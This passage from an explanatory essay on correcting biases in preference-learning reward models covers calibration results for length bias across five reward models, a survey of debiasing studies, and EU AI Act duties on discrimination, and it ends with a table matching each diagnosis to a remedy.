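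But a reward model used to select an answer compares only answers to the same prompt. A request for an essay produces longer answers than a request for a date. If essays also score higher, length and score will be correlated across prompts, even if length makes no difference to the choice between two essays. A correction fitted to answers from all the prompts will still deduct points for length. The next table shows the correlation between length and score within prompts, and the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred answers selected after calibration to those selected before it.

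| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Preference for the calibrated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

After the correction, three reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's bias against longer answers grew. On school mathematics problems, the correction instead left all five models favouring longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on these problems also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

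The effects on the judge's preferences were small and didn't closely follow the correlations. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the best result even though it ended up with the strongest bias against length. The researchers used only one calibration strength, although Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust it. For comparison, the researchers also tested an earlier method that some of them had developed. It improved the choices of four models but made those of AllenAI-Llama-8B worse. Both methods can help, but neither is safe to use without checking the results for the particular reward model.

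Such checks are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, including ODIN, Zhao and colleagues' method and C2PO. None reported enough to certify success. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own retests. Twelve showed it rising but didn't report what happened to the other faulty features. The remaining 13 either didn't measure the effect on the policy's true reward or didn't separate it from other changes. These gaps in reporting don't show that the methods failed, and some of the 12 may well have removed a bias cleanly.

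### One audit, separate verdicts

If correcting one bias can change another, developers should measure them together, even if the biases are wrong for different reasons. A team that reduces padding should check whether stereotypes have become more common, and a team that reduces stereotypes should check length, confidence and relevance. Dedicated reward models that avoid stereotypes more tend to favour relevant sentences less, which hints at a trade-off between the two.

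Lamparth and colleagues' policy experiment covered length, confidence and sycophancy, so extending its lesson to stereotypes is an inference. The theorem applies to any measurable feature, which makes a shift towards stereotypes possible in principle. A length penalty might cause one, because avoiding an assumption often takes extra words. "He or she" is longer than "she", and a story that gives its nurse a history is longer than one that relies on a stock character. But a shorter answer also has less room for stereotypes, so whether the penalty causes a shift is an empirical question.

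A joint audit can still reach separate verdicts. Contaminated success is a success in the sense that average true reward rose despite the change in another feature. Averaging is a sensible way to weigh slight overconfidence against much less padding, since the same reader usually experiences both. It is less convincing if a chatbot saves millions of users a few seconds each but starts to portray Muslims as terrorists, because enough saved seconds could outweigh the portrayals. Someone who thinks that demeaning people wrongs them will want a separate limit on such portrayals, whatever happens to the average.

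An audit also covers only the features on its list, so Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.

### Legal duties

The law also treats the two faults differently. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". There is no equivalent duty to correct verbosity. If a school's essay grader counted as high-risk, the rule could cover its length bias because of the effect on pupils from a particular ethnic group, but it would not cover the same bias in an answer about the tides.

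The amendment also makes it easier to look for discrimination. Measuring whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may require data about people's ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the use is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards. For a chatbot that isn't high-risk, the amendment permits this investigation but doesn't require it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also moved the deadlines for the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

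### From diagnosis to remedy

The table matches each diagnosis with a remedy, a suitable decision-maker and a test of success. A single bias can require remedies from more than one row, and every remedy requires a check on what else changed in the policy's answers.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Who should decide | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model relies on length, though its raters did not | Subtract length or score it separately | Engineers | The policy's answers improve, and confidence and sycophancy don't get worse |
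| The raters overvalue padding | Correct for their habit | Developers, using evidence about what helps users | Users learn or do more with the new answers, even if agreement with raters falls |
| Scores are less accurate for one group | Collect better data from that group, or limit the gap in accuracy | Developers, together with members of the group | The group's errors fall without a rise in anyone else's |
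| Raters disagree, and a minority loses out | Change who rates or how their votes count | People accountable to both sides, who publish the rule | The minority gets better answers, at a cost to others that the decision-makers can defend |
| The raters share a prejudice | Overrule them | People accountable for the system, after hearing from those the prejudice affects | The policy expresses the prejudice less often and still answers the question |
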